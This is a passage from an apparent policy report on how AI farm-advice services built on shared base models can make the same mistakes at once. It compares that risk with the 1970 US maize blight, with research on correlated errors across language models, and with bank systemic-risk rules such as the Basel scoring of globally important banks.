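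Breeders raise yields by repeatedly crossing their best lines, which also makes varieties more alike. The National Research Council's 1993 review attributes about half of the growth in US yields over the previous 30 to 50 years to better varieties, and puts the gain in maize from breeding at about 3% a year. On national averages, breeding was well worth the risk of uniformity. If an epidemic took 14% of the crop once every 20 years, the average loss would be 0.7% of a harvest per year, while each year's 3% gain is permanent.

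This argument justifies modern hybrids but not the shared cytoplasm, which was used to save labour. Companies could have kept nearly all of the higher yield while using more than one type of cytoplasm or paying people to remove tassels from part of the seed crop. The 1993 review also distinguishes uniformity from vulnerability. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but a fungus nearly wiped them out because they all lacked resistance to it, while a uniform crop is safe from a disease it can resist. Diversity protects a crop only if the plants differ in the genes that a disease exploits, so growing a mixture of wheat varieties slows a disease only if some of them resist it.

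### How far the comparison with AI advice holds

Farm chatbots can share a hidden component in the same way, because many brands may run on one base model. Counting the brands would not reveal this, just as the 1972 report's figures on leading varieties would not have shown that most hybrids had the same cytoplasm. A ministry that wants independent sources of advice therefore has to ask developers which models, documents and forecasts they use.

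The blight also shows how sensible separate choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose that the component would save the seed industry 100 units a year if all seed contained it, and that the expected yearly loss from blight is 100x², where x is the share of seed that contains it. The loss rises with the square of x because each vulnerable field is in more danger when more of the fields around it are vulnerable. The industry and its customers together gain

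100x − 100x² = 100x(1 − x).

This is greatest, at 25 units, when half of the seed contains the component, and falls to zero when all of it does. A company with 1% of the market saves 1 unit by using the component, while its own customers' expected loss is x units. The rest of the added loss falls on other companies' customers. Since x is below 1 until every company uses the component, using it always looks worthwhile, even to a company that cares about its customers' losses as much as its own. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to developers choosing a base model if losses from bad advice are convex.

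Real seed companies had less reason to be careful than this. Iowa farmers sued about sixty of them over losses of 100 million bushels, but the state's supreme court rejected the joint claim. Some farmers who then sued individually received settlements that covered court costs.

Bad advice does not spread the way the blight did. Race T multiplied on the plants it infected, so one diseased field endangered the next, whereas a wrong recommendation harms more farmers only if the software or a person repeats it. The fungus population also adapted to the crop. In *Association of Mating Type and Virulence in Helminthosporium maydis*, Leonard tested diseased leaves from 1971 and found the older race O in only 12% of those from the South and in none from Iowa or New York. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found the toxin genes in ancestral species, so the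 ability to make the toxin is probably ancient. The vast area of maize on which a strain with that ability could thrive was new. A chatbot's error about a weedkiller does not become more common because more farmers plant sesame. The nearest equivalent in farm advice is a recommendation to spray that makes a pest multiply, as spraying did in Indonesia.

Bad advice can, however, spread faster than the blight, which took half a year to cross the country and needed damp weather. A text message reaches every district on the same day. Farmers can ignore a message, as about 98 in 100 did in the East African trials, but US growers in 1970 had no such choice about the cytoplasm in their seed, which most of them had never heard of.

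## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy for shared errors is to use several AI models. A ministry could give different farmers different models, so that one model's mistake harms only some of them. Or it could put every question to several models and send the answer that most of them give. Both arrangements work well if the models make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, the ministry is little better protected than with one model, like the farmer in 1970 who bought three brands of maize with the same cytoplasm.

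Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decisions rely on the same model or on models that share parts. Most of their work is on hiring, exam questions and forecasting, so it applies only indirectly to farming.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a rare disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

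Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. A firm using its own judgement ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is better and ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. They miss the excellent candidate only when she is ranked last, so one of them hires her 85% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the second firm makes its own ranking and picks her over the remaining candidate 70% of the time. (It ranks her first in 60% of cases, and in half of the cases where it ranks her second, the first firm has already hired the person above her.) One of the firms therefore hires her 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88).

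The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| **Firm uses its own judgement** | 40.5% | 44% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

The result depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's judgement is worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that several standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but in another common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. An algorithm that is almost always right leaves both firms better off. The losses in their examples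 are small, about 4% in one case and 0.551 against 0.552 in another. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

This result depends on rivalry, which most farm advice doesn't involve. Only one firm can hire the excellent candidate, but a million farmers can all sow on the right date. Without rivalry, the more accurate model is better for the average farmer, and sharing it does extra harm only if losses are convex. Rivalry matters when farmers choose what to grow for a local market, as in the onion example, or compete for the last bags of seed. Even then the result applies only loosely, because one more onion grower lowers the price slightly rather than taking the whole market.

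Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, offers a model designed for farms. Each farm follows one model's fertiliser recommendation. The total loss has two parts: the farms' own errors, and a penalty that rises with the square of the average error across all farms. Let r₁ and r₂ be the error rates of the best and second-best models, c the share of a model's error that is common to all its users, and λ the weight of the penalty. With many farms, and if the two models' common errors are unrelated, moving some farms to the less accurate model reduces the total loss when

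λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2c·r₁).

Diversity therefore sacrifices little accuracy when the second model is nearly as good as the first. Belgaid applied this to tests of nine types of model on Moroccan cereals. Spreading farms over three models, while letting the average error rise by at most 10%, cut the calculated loss by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' common errors, the gain fell to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 it practically disappeared. Belgaid assumed these correlations and the values of λ and c, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the case for using several models depends mainly on how similar their errors are.

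### How many independent opinions a group of models is worth

Suppose that N models estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. By the same reasoning as for the number of farmers harmed, the error variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (N−1)ρ] / N.

The average of M independent models would have an error variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

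M = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ].

M, the effective number of models, equals N when the correlation ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ by having AI models bet. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each started with $100. For each of 50 questions, they could bet on a true answer or a false one, after seeing the current price. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. In a separate test of four small models, the average correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68, which gives

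10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12 ≈ 1.4.

Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error, and using 40 copies did not help. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten different models worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The formula for these equivalents is exact for averages of numbers but approximate for bets on two answers.

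Larger models from competing companies were no more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes the forecasting site Metaculus had already recorded. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of such models increases. All three also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they all make in the same direction.

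Part of Spiro's correlation arises because the forecasters are predicting the same events. If two forecasters working independently both give a 70% chance to something that then doesn't happen, both are wrong by 0.7. The correlations Spiro cites for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, come from other research, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

Questions that call for a rough numerical estimate are closer to asking for a fertiliser dose or a sowing date. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 such questions. On any one question, the answers from copies of a model varied independently around that model's usual answer. But the usual answer was often far off, so across all questions the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.91. In the terms used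 earlier for chatbots, these were mostly fixed errors, not random slips. Combining thirty copies' answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%.

After three rounds of discussion, the copies' answers were 93% less spread out but not much more accurate, and the error they had in common was almost unchanged.

| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
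| Begin and colleagues | Ten different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | Three models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The rows for ten and thirty different models are calculated from correlations between pairs, because neither study had that many models. The models are small or about two years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily less alike.

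### What makes two models fail alike

The largest study suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public set of test results from Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

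Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company, were similar in size or shared an underlying architecture. So did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. The regression on the Helm data predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Accurate models still do less harm overall, because they are wrong less often. But as models improve, a second one becomes less likely to give a different answer when the first is wrong.

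Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A ministry that bought both to check one against the other would rarely have seen them disagree when both were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. The marking models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they counted shared mistakes as correct. This matters for farm chatbots because the developers of some, including Pezego, use a language model to score answers.

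Training can make copies of a model more alike. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Making the copies choose their words more randomly reduced the correlation, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62% at the setting that reduced it most.

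Models may also learn errors from the people who wrote their training text. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters already tended to be wrong on the same subjects as the models (r = 0.87), though the correlation is based on only five subjects. If farm chatbots learn outdated advice from old manuals, an extension worker trained on those manuals would not be an independent check.

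Some pairs of models are much more independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This conflicts with the finding that accurate models are more alike. Because the result comes from a single pair and so few tasks, it shows that independence is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is.

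### Similar models or hard questions

Two models can get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. Suppose no model errs on half the questions in a test, and each model has a 40% chance of error on each of the rest. Two unconnected models would each be wrong on 20% of all questions, and both would be wrong on 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), giving a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If every question were equally hard and each model were still wrong 20% of the time, both would be wrong on only 4%.

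In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used, this time allowing for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

This result does not show that the models are independent, because the method can miss monoculture when all the models in the data are similar. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no excess agreement, because it treated every question that they all got wrong as a hard one. Adding other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, showed that OpenAI's models did fail alike. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the method had missed monoculture in the Helm data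 in the same way. The Hugging Face models were more varied and clustered more by developer than by skill, which is good evidence of real monoculture.

If a question about a new pest is so hard that every model gets it wrong, a farmer gets bad advice from all of them, just as she would if they failed because they were too similar. The raw correlation between the models' errors is therefore the right measure of her risk. A ministry choosing a remedy also needs to know why the models fail together, because a model with different training could help if they are too similar, but better evidence about the pest is needed if the question is hard for everyone. Human advisers would probably find such a question hard too, so the models' shared failure on it is a weak argument for preferring human advisers to AI.

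### What different training can and cannot fix

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They prove that the answer depends on why a model fails.

Sometimes a model makes a mistake because of chance in training, such as a random starting point. Retraining on the same data can then produce a model that gets the case right. Under certain conditions, the probability that all the trained versions fail falls exponentially with the number of versions.

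In other cases the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one farm in 1,000 has an unusual soil and a developer collects data from 1,000 random farms. The chance that none of them has this soil is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, every model trained on the data may give farmers with that soil the same bad advice. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer needs data from about 4,600 farms. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems no training method can avoid this need for more data. Their proofs cover models that sort cases into two classes, which is much simpler than what a chatbot does.

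*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten AI weather models, including AIFS, all trained mainly on the ERA5 dataset. Training them on more years of ERA5 would not correct the rainfall errors they learn from it, because the added data has the same bias.

### Dividing farmers between models or combining the answers

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. They accept that several equally good algorithms make better use of information than one. But they argue that a single system combining all the algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, although they are unsure how practical this is. Such a system sends every farmer the same answer, so its errors are more correlated across farmers than if the farmers were divided between models, but it can still be safer if it is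 wrong less often.

To compare the two, suppose three models each serve a third of ten million farmers, and each model is wrong for all its users in one season out of a hundred. If any two models' errors have a correlation of r, the errors in the advice given to two random farmers have a correlation of (1 + 2r)/3, which is 1 divided by the effective number of models. The table applies the illustrative loss formula from the beginning. It assumes that models that fail together give the same wrong answer, and that the correlation of 0.6 comes from seasons in which all three fail.

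| Arrangement | Expected loss if r = 0 | Expected loss if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 1,100,000 units | 1,100,000 units |
| A third of farmers on each model | 440,000 | about 830,000 |
| Everyone gets the majority answer | about 33,000 | about 670,000 |

If the models' errors are independent, taking the majority answer almost eliminates the loss. At a correlation of 0.6, near the middle of the measured range, taking the majority answer removes about 40% of the loss, and dividing the farmers among the models removes about a quarter. Both gains are useful, but a single model that failed half as often would reduce the loss more than either method.

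Real votes have been less accurate than this calculation suggests, because real models are not equally good. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that for numerical estimates, mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with groups of copies of the same model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

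Combining models chosen for their differences reduces errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended questions, then used this measure to select groups of five. On ten other tests, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' replies, so a developer could apply it to farm chatbots without knowing which models they run on.

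### Farm questions and farmers' languages

None of these studies measured how often different models make the same mistake on farmers' questions. Belgaid's fertiliser study is the closest in subject, but it assumes its correlations rather than measuring them. Singh and colleagues tested several models on the same questions from Bihar but scored each model separately. Two models with the same score may fail on the same questions or on different ones.

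Much of the material for such a study already exists. *AgriEval* (2025) contains 14,697 multiple-choice questions on agriculture, in Chinese, from university and professional exams. Researchers could give these questions to several models and count the shared wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did. However, exam questions are more clearly defined than the ones farmers ask by phone, and the results might not apply to other countries.

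In Durgude's comparison of four chatbots, errors on sowing dates differed more than errors on fertiliser, which suggests that how closely models' errors match varies by subject. Services with unrelated models can also rely on the same faulty document, so testing the models alone would understate the shared errors.

The language of a question could make models' mistakes more or less alike. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared models' answers to general exam questions in many languages and found that different models agreed more in languages with plenty of training text. Errors in Gikuyu or Odia might therefore be less alike than errors in English, although the paper did not look at mistakes separately. But many farm services first translate the question into English, often with the same software, so a translation error would give all their models the same wrong question.

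## Bank contagion and rules based on size

Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Before it, they had mostly judged each bank alone and tried to hold every bank's chance of failure to the same limit, such as 0.1%. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the Oxford zoologist Robert May argued that the limit should instead depend on how much damage a bank's failure would do to the whole system. If one bank's failure would do ten times as much damage as another's, its chance of failing should be about a tenth as high. AI laws that grade farm advice by what a single farmer does with it are closer to the older approach.

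### How one bank's failure reaches others

The most obvious link between banks is debt. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 lent to other banks, and capital of 5, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by 5. If it loses a tenth of its other assets, or 8, it fails, owing 3 more than it has. Four banks that had lent to it equally would lose 0.75 each, which they could easily bear if they also had capital of 5. Haldane and May explain that losses on loans usually shrink as they spread, because several creditors share them. But if the losses are large enough to make the creditors fail too, more banks fail at once in a well-connected network.

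Losses from forced sales grow as they spread. When a failing bank sells its bonds in a hurry, the price drops, and every other bank with the same bonds takes a loss, even if it never lent the failing bank anything. Suppose the price falls by 2% for each bank that has to sell. A bank with assets of 100, half of them in those bonds, and capital of 5 loses 1 each time, so five failures elsewhere use up its capital. Banks that fear for their own funding add to the damage by calling in their loans to other banks, which then call in theirs.

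Banks can also get into trouble together without any of them failing first, and this is the closest parallel to a shared advisory system. Before the crisis, banks managed their risks with the same value-at-risk models, which use past prices to estimate how much a bank could lose on a bad day. When prices start to swing more, the estimates rise at every bank at once, and banks with similar assets all have a reason to sell.

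### Why safer banks can make a riskier system

Nicholas Beale and colleagues, one of them May, modelled the problem in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). Each bank in their model divides its money among several assets and fails if its total loss passes a limit. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money widely. But if every bank does this, they all end up with much the same assets and fail in the same years. The model gives the cost to society as

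cost = kˢ,

where k is the number of banks that fail together and s is at least 1. If s is 1, a failure costs the same however many other banks fail. If s is above 1, the loss is convex, and at s = 2, two failures together cost four times as much as one.

An invented example with two banks and two unrelated assets shows how this works. Each year, each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing everything. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its money.

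A bank with all its money in one asset fails in 10% of years. If the other bank specialises in the other asset, both fail in only 1% of years (0.1 × 0.1). A bank that puts half its money in each asset can survive a 30% fall in one of them, because it loses only 15% overall. It fails if either asset becomes worthless or if both fall by 30%, and the chance of that is

(1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 4.6%.

Diversifying therefore cuts a bank's own risk by more than half, whatever the other bank does, so both banks will diversify. They then hold the same assets, and if one fails, the other does too.

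| | Each bank specialises in a different asset | Both banks diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |
| Expected cost if s = 1 | 0.200 | 0.092 |
| Expected cost if s = 2 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Expected cost if s = 3 | 0.260 | 0.368 |

The regulator should agree with the banks at s = 1 and s = 2, and disagree with them at s = 3. In this example the two arrangements cost the same when a double failure is exactly five times as bad as a single one. More generally, if f is the share of losses that wipe out an asset completely, banks that differ cost society less when

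2ˢ > 1/f.

Here f is one in five. If half of all losses were total, any convexity would be enough to favour banks that differ. If no losses were total, diversifying would always be better, because two diversified banks would fail together no more often than two specialists. So the case for variety holds only if joint failures are very costly and shocks are big enough to ruin even a diversified bank. The assets must also not collapse together, or the specialists would fail together anyway.

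Haldane and May use a simpler example, which supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. There are N banks and N unrelated assets, and each asset has a small chance ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, the chance that all of them fail is εᴺ. If every bank holds an equal share of everything, it is Nᴺεᴺ/N!. With an ε of 1%, diversifying doubles the chance that two banks both fail, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and makes the chance that ten banks all fail more than 2,700 times as high. But with two banks, each bank's own chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to 2 in 10,000, because a diversified bank in this example fails only if both assets collapse. A regulator should therefore want the banks to differ only if a double failure were at least about 200 times as bad as a single one.

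Diversification does much worse in other models. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that it becomes harmful once about 2% of shocks come from a "fat-tailed" distribution, one in which extreme losses are fairly common. In the two-bank formula, if total losses were that rare, variety would be justified only if a double failure cost 50 times as much as a single one. The point at which diversification becomes harmful therefore depends heavily on the model, which makes it awkward to base a rule on it.

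### Banks, food webs and diseases

May's earlier work was on ecosystems. In the 1960s many ecologists believed that a food web with more links was more stable. May showed in the 1970s that a large, randomly connected ecosystem becomes unstable once

mα² > 1,

where m is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. With ten links per species, the web is stable at a strength of 0.3 (10 × 0.09 = 0.9) but not at 0.35 (about 1.2). Haldane and May thought that banks, which had grown larger and more entangled, might have crossed a similar line.

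Haldane and May also drew on the study of disease. A few people with very many contacts can cause most of an epidemic, so doctors get the best results by concentrating on these "super-spreaders". They recommended much larger capital buffers for super-spreader banks. They also wanted regulators to encourage banks to differ in their assets, business models and risk models, and to consider dividing the system into compartments so that a failure in one could not spread to the rest.

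*Nature* printed two replies to Haldane and May in the same issue. The physicist Neil Johnson, in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, compared their approach to scaling up a paper plane to the size of a 747 and asking people to fly in it. Tiny changes in a network model's assumptions can turn a stable system into an unstable one, so he wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone suggested policies. He pointed out that Haldane and May had borrowed a model of the growth of derivatives trading whose creators had written that it needed "quantitative estimates of the parameters". The economist Thomas Lux was more sympathetic. He blamed economists for studying the typical bank and neglecting how banks affect one another, but he agreed that regulators needed data on the real network and on why banks choose the links they do.

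Johnson's objection is strong against the food-web formula, which assumes random links, because Haldane and May note that the links between real banks are far from random. It is weaker against the claim that banks with the same assets fail together, which does not depend on the comparison with ecology. Likewise, farmers who get the same wrong sowing date will be wrong together whether or not the comparison with banks is sound, but how much extra harm follows has to be measured.

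### The score and the capital charge

Regulators adopted a rule that follows the idea of super-spreaders. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, named the first global systemically important banks, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The FSB identifies these banks using a scoring method from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards.

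The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator, a bank's score is

10,000 × (the bank's amount) / (the total for all banks in the sample),

so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The sample includes the 75 largest banks in the world. Each category counts for a fifth of the final score. The table shows an invented bank from a 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, before trading volume joined the indicators of substitutability.

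| Category | What the indicators measure | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnection | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 208 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, and help with issuing shares and bonds | 837, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 392 |
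| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 63 |
| **Average** | | **283** |

Substitutability measures how hard it would be for customers to find another bank to do the same job. The committee capped this category because it raised the scores of banks that dominate payments or the safekeeping of assets more than intended. Without the cap, the example bank would score 350.

A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, and supervisors can also require this of a bank that scores less. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* gives the amounts as a share of risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The numbers of banks come from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the FSB's list of 25 November.

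| Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including HSBC and Bank of America |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |

The example bank would need an extra 1.5%, or $15 billion if its risk-weighted assets were $1 trillion. A bank that falls short has to agree a plan to rebuild its capital, and supervisors limit its dividends until it has done so. The committee keeps the top category empty as a deterrent and would add a higher one if a bank ever entered it.

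The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and, by design, excludes how likely the failure is. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same business get the same score. Under a similar rule for farm advice, a developer could not get a lower grade by showing that its system seldom errs. The rule would still be reasonable, because a good record is weak evidence about rare shared errors, as the earlier arithmetic showed, whereas a ministry can estimate fairly well how many farmers use a service.

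The Basel score also misses the danger in Beale's model because it measures each bank separately and never compares one bank's assets or risk models with another's. Twenty medium-sized banks with identical loans and the same risk model could all score below 130, though they would probably fail together.

### Whether the rule has worked

The lists are weak evidence of whether the banking system has become safer. The 29 banks on the 2026 list are the same as in 2025, with BNP Paribas moving up one category and the Japanese bank MUFG moving down one. The extra capital requirement did not stop Industrial and Commercial Bank of China from moving up a category in 2025, which raised its requirement from 1.5% to 2%. A shorter list would not prove that the system had become safer either. Each score is a share of a total, so every bank in the sample could double in size without changing any score.

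The bank failures of March 2023 are more informative. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, including the extra charge, but its customers withdrew their money anyway, and the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS. Silicon Valley Bank was far too small for the list. Even so, the US government guaranteed all of its deposits because it feared runs on other banks, partly because many of them had also lost money on bonds when interest rates rose. The charge may still have prevented other failures, but its effect is hard to separate because regulators introduced it alongside stricter rules for all banks.

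### Financial regulators on shared AI models

Since 2025, AI has led regulators to return to the question of firms that behave alike. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), raised it in a speech in Frankfurt in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports the concern that firms relying on similar AI models could all react the same way. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI. Most current uses leave it little autonomy, but Lagarde said AI agents were starting to get more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

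Banks and asset managers use AI for different purposes, such as scoring borrowers, detecting fraud and managing portfolios. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), an ECB paper from November, found that a common technology could still expose them all to the same risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). This is a problem for use-case classification, which would put fraud detection and credit scoring in separate categories. If a farm advice chatbot and a rural lender's credit software ran on the same base model, one fault might give a farmer bad advice and also lead the lender to refuse her the loan she needed to recover from it.

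The evidence that AI will make firms move together is mixed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, ran simulations with two kinds of AI. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action pays best, coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws money because others are. Language models were less prone to runs, and their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. This seems to conflict with the finding that language models often choose the same wrong answers in tests. A possible explanation is that a run depends on guesses about what others will do, while a test question has a fixed answer. Most farm questions also have a fixed answer, so the test results are probably the better guide to farm advice.

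Regulators have so far done more to study the risk than to limit it. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board published a report on AI and systemic risk in December 2025. The report treats the harm partly as an externality, a cost that a firm imposes on others and has little reason to avoid (ESRB 2025). SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a summary by the same researchers, acknowledges that AI's wider economic effects remain uncertain. In 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 principles for financial firms that adopt AI, according to Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation. The principles cover governance and risk management within firms. Careful management at every firm would be welcome, but it would not by itself stop them all from choosing the same model.

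### How far farmers resemble banks

Farmers owe each other much less than banks do, and their debts are mostly helpful. In the Indian villages that Townsend studied, loans and gifts between households spread one family's loss over many others, much as four creditors can absorb a small bank's failure. A farmer who loses her crop does not usually bankrupt her neighbour. Most of the harm from a shared error therefore comes from many farmers suffering the same loss at once, rather than from one farmer's failure causing the next.

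A shared lender changes this. The banks that cut credit in Zimbabwe in 1997 did so before the season, but a lender can also fail after one. Suppose a rural lender has made 1,000 loans of 100 units each, has capital of 10,000 units and loses half of any loan that a farmer cannot repay. If 50 farmers default, it loses 2,500 units and survives, as it would with up to 200 defaults. If a bad recommendation leads 300 farmers to default, it loses 15,000 units and fails, and the 700 borrowers who did not default have to find credit elsewhere. This is real contagion, and it makes losses jump once an error is large enough to bring down the lender. How often this would happen depends on how much capital rural lenders have and whether they also lend in other regions.

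Losses spread in a similar way through input dealers and markets, as seed shortages and as low prices when a whole district sells its bullocks. But they spread more slowly than losses between banks. A bank run can be over in days, while a farm lender's losses build up over a season, which gives a government time to lend it money or postpone repayments. A sudden fall in prices can also cause a risk model to trigger more sales, which lower prices further. Apart from cases like Indonesia's spraying, bad farm advice does not reinforce itself in this way.

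Beale's model carries over best because it does not depend on debts between the parties. The two banks become two farming regions, each with its own advisory model that misleads all the region's farmers in 10% of seasons, independently of the other. A better model, shared by both regions, would mislead all their farmers in 4.6% of seasons. Under the illustrative loss formula from the beginning, a failure in both regions is 11/3, or about 3.7, times as bad as a failure in one. Sharing the better model leads to lower expected losses whenever this ratio is below five, so the regions should share it. With the ratio at 11/3, the same holds for any shared model that fails in less than about 5.9% of seasons. Separate models would be the better choice only if losses rose more steeply than in that formula or if the shared model were only slightly more accurate.

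The remedy applies less well to farm advice. A bank's capital absorbs the bank's own losses, but when farm advice is wrong, the farmers bear the loss. The software company's capital helps them only if the company has to pay compensation.

The scoring method is more useful. A ministry could measure a service's size by counting the farmers who act on its advice, and its substitutability by asking whether those farmers have anyone else to consult. A chatbot in a district without extension workers would then score higher than one with the same number of users in a district with plenty. The ministry would also have to add a measure of how much the services have in common, which the Basel Committee left out.

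## How AI laws grade farm advice

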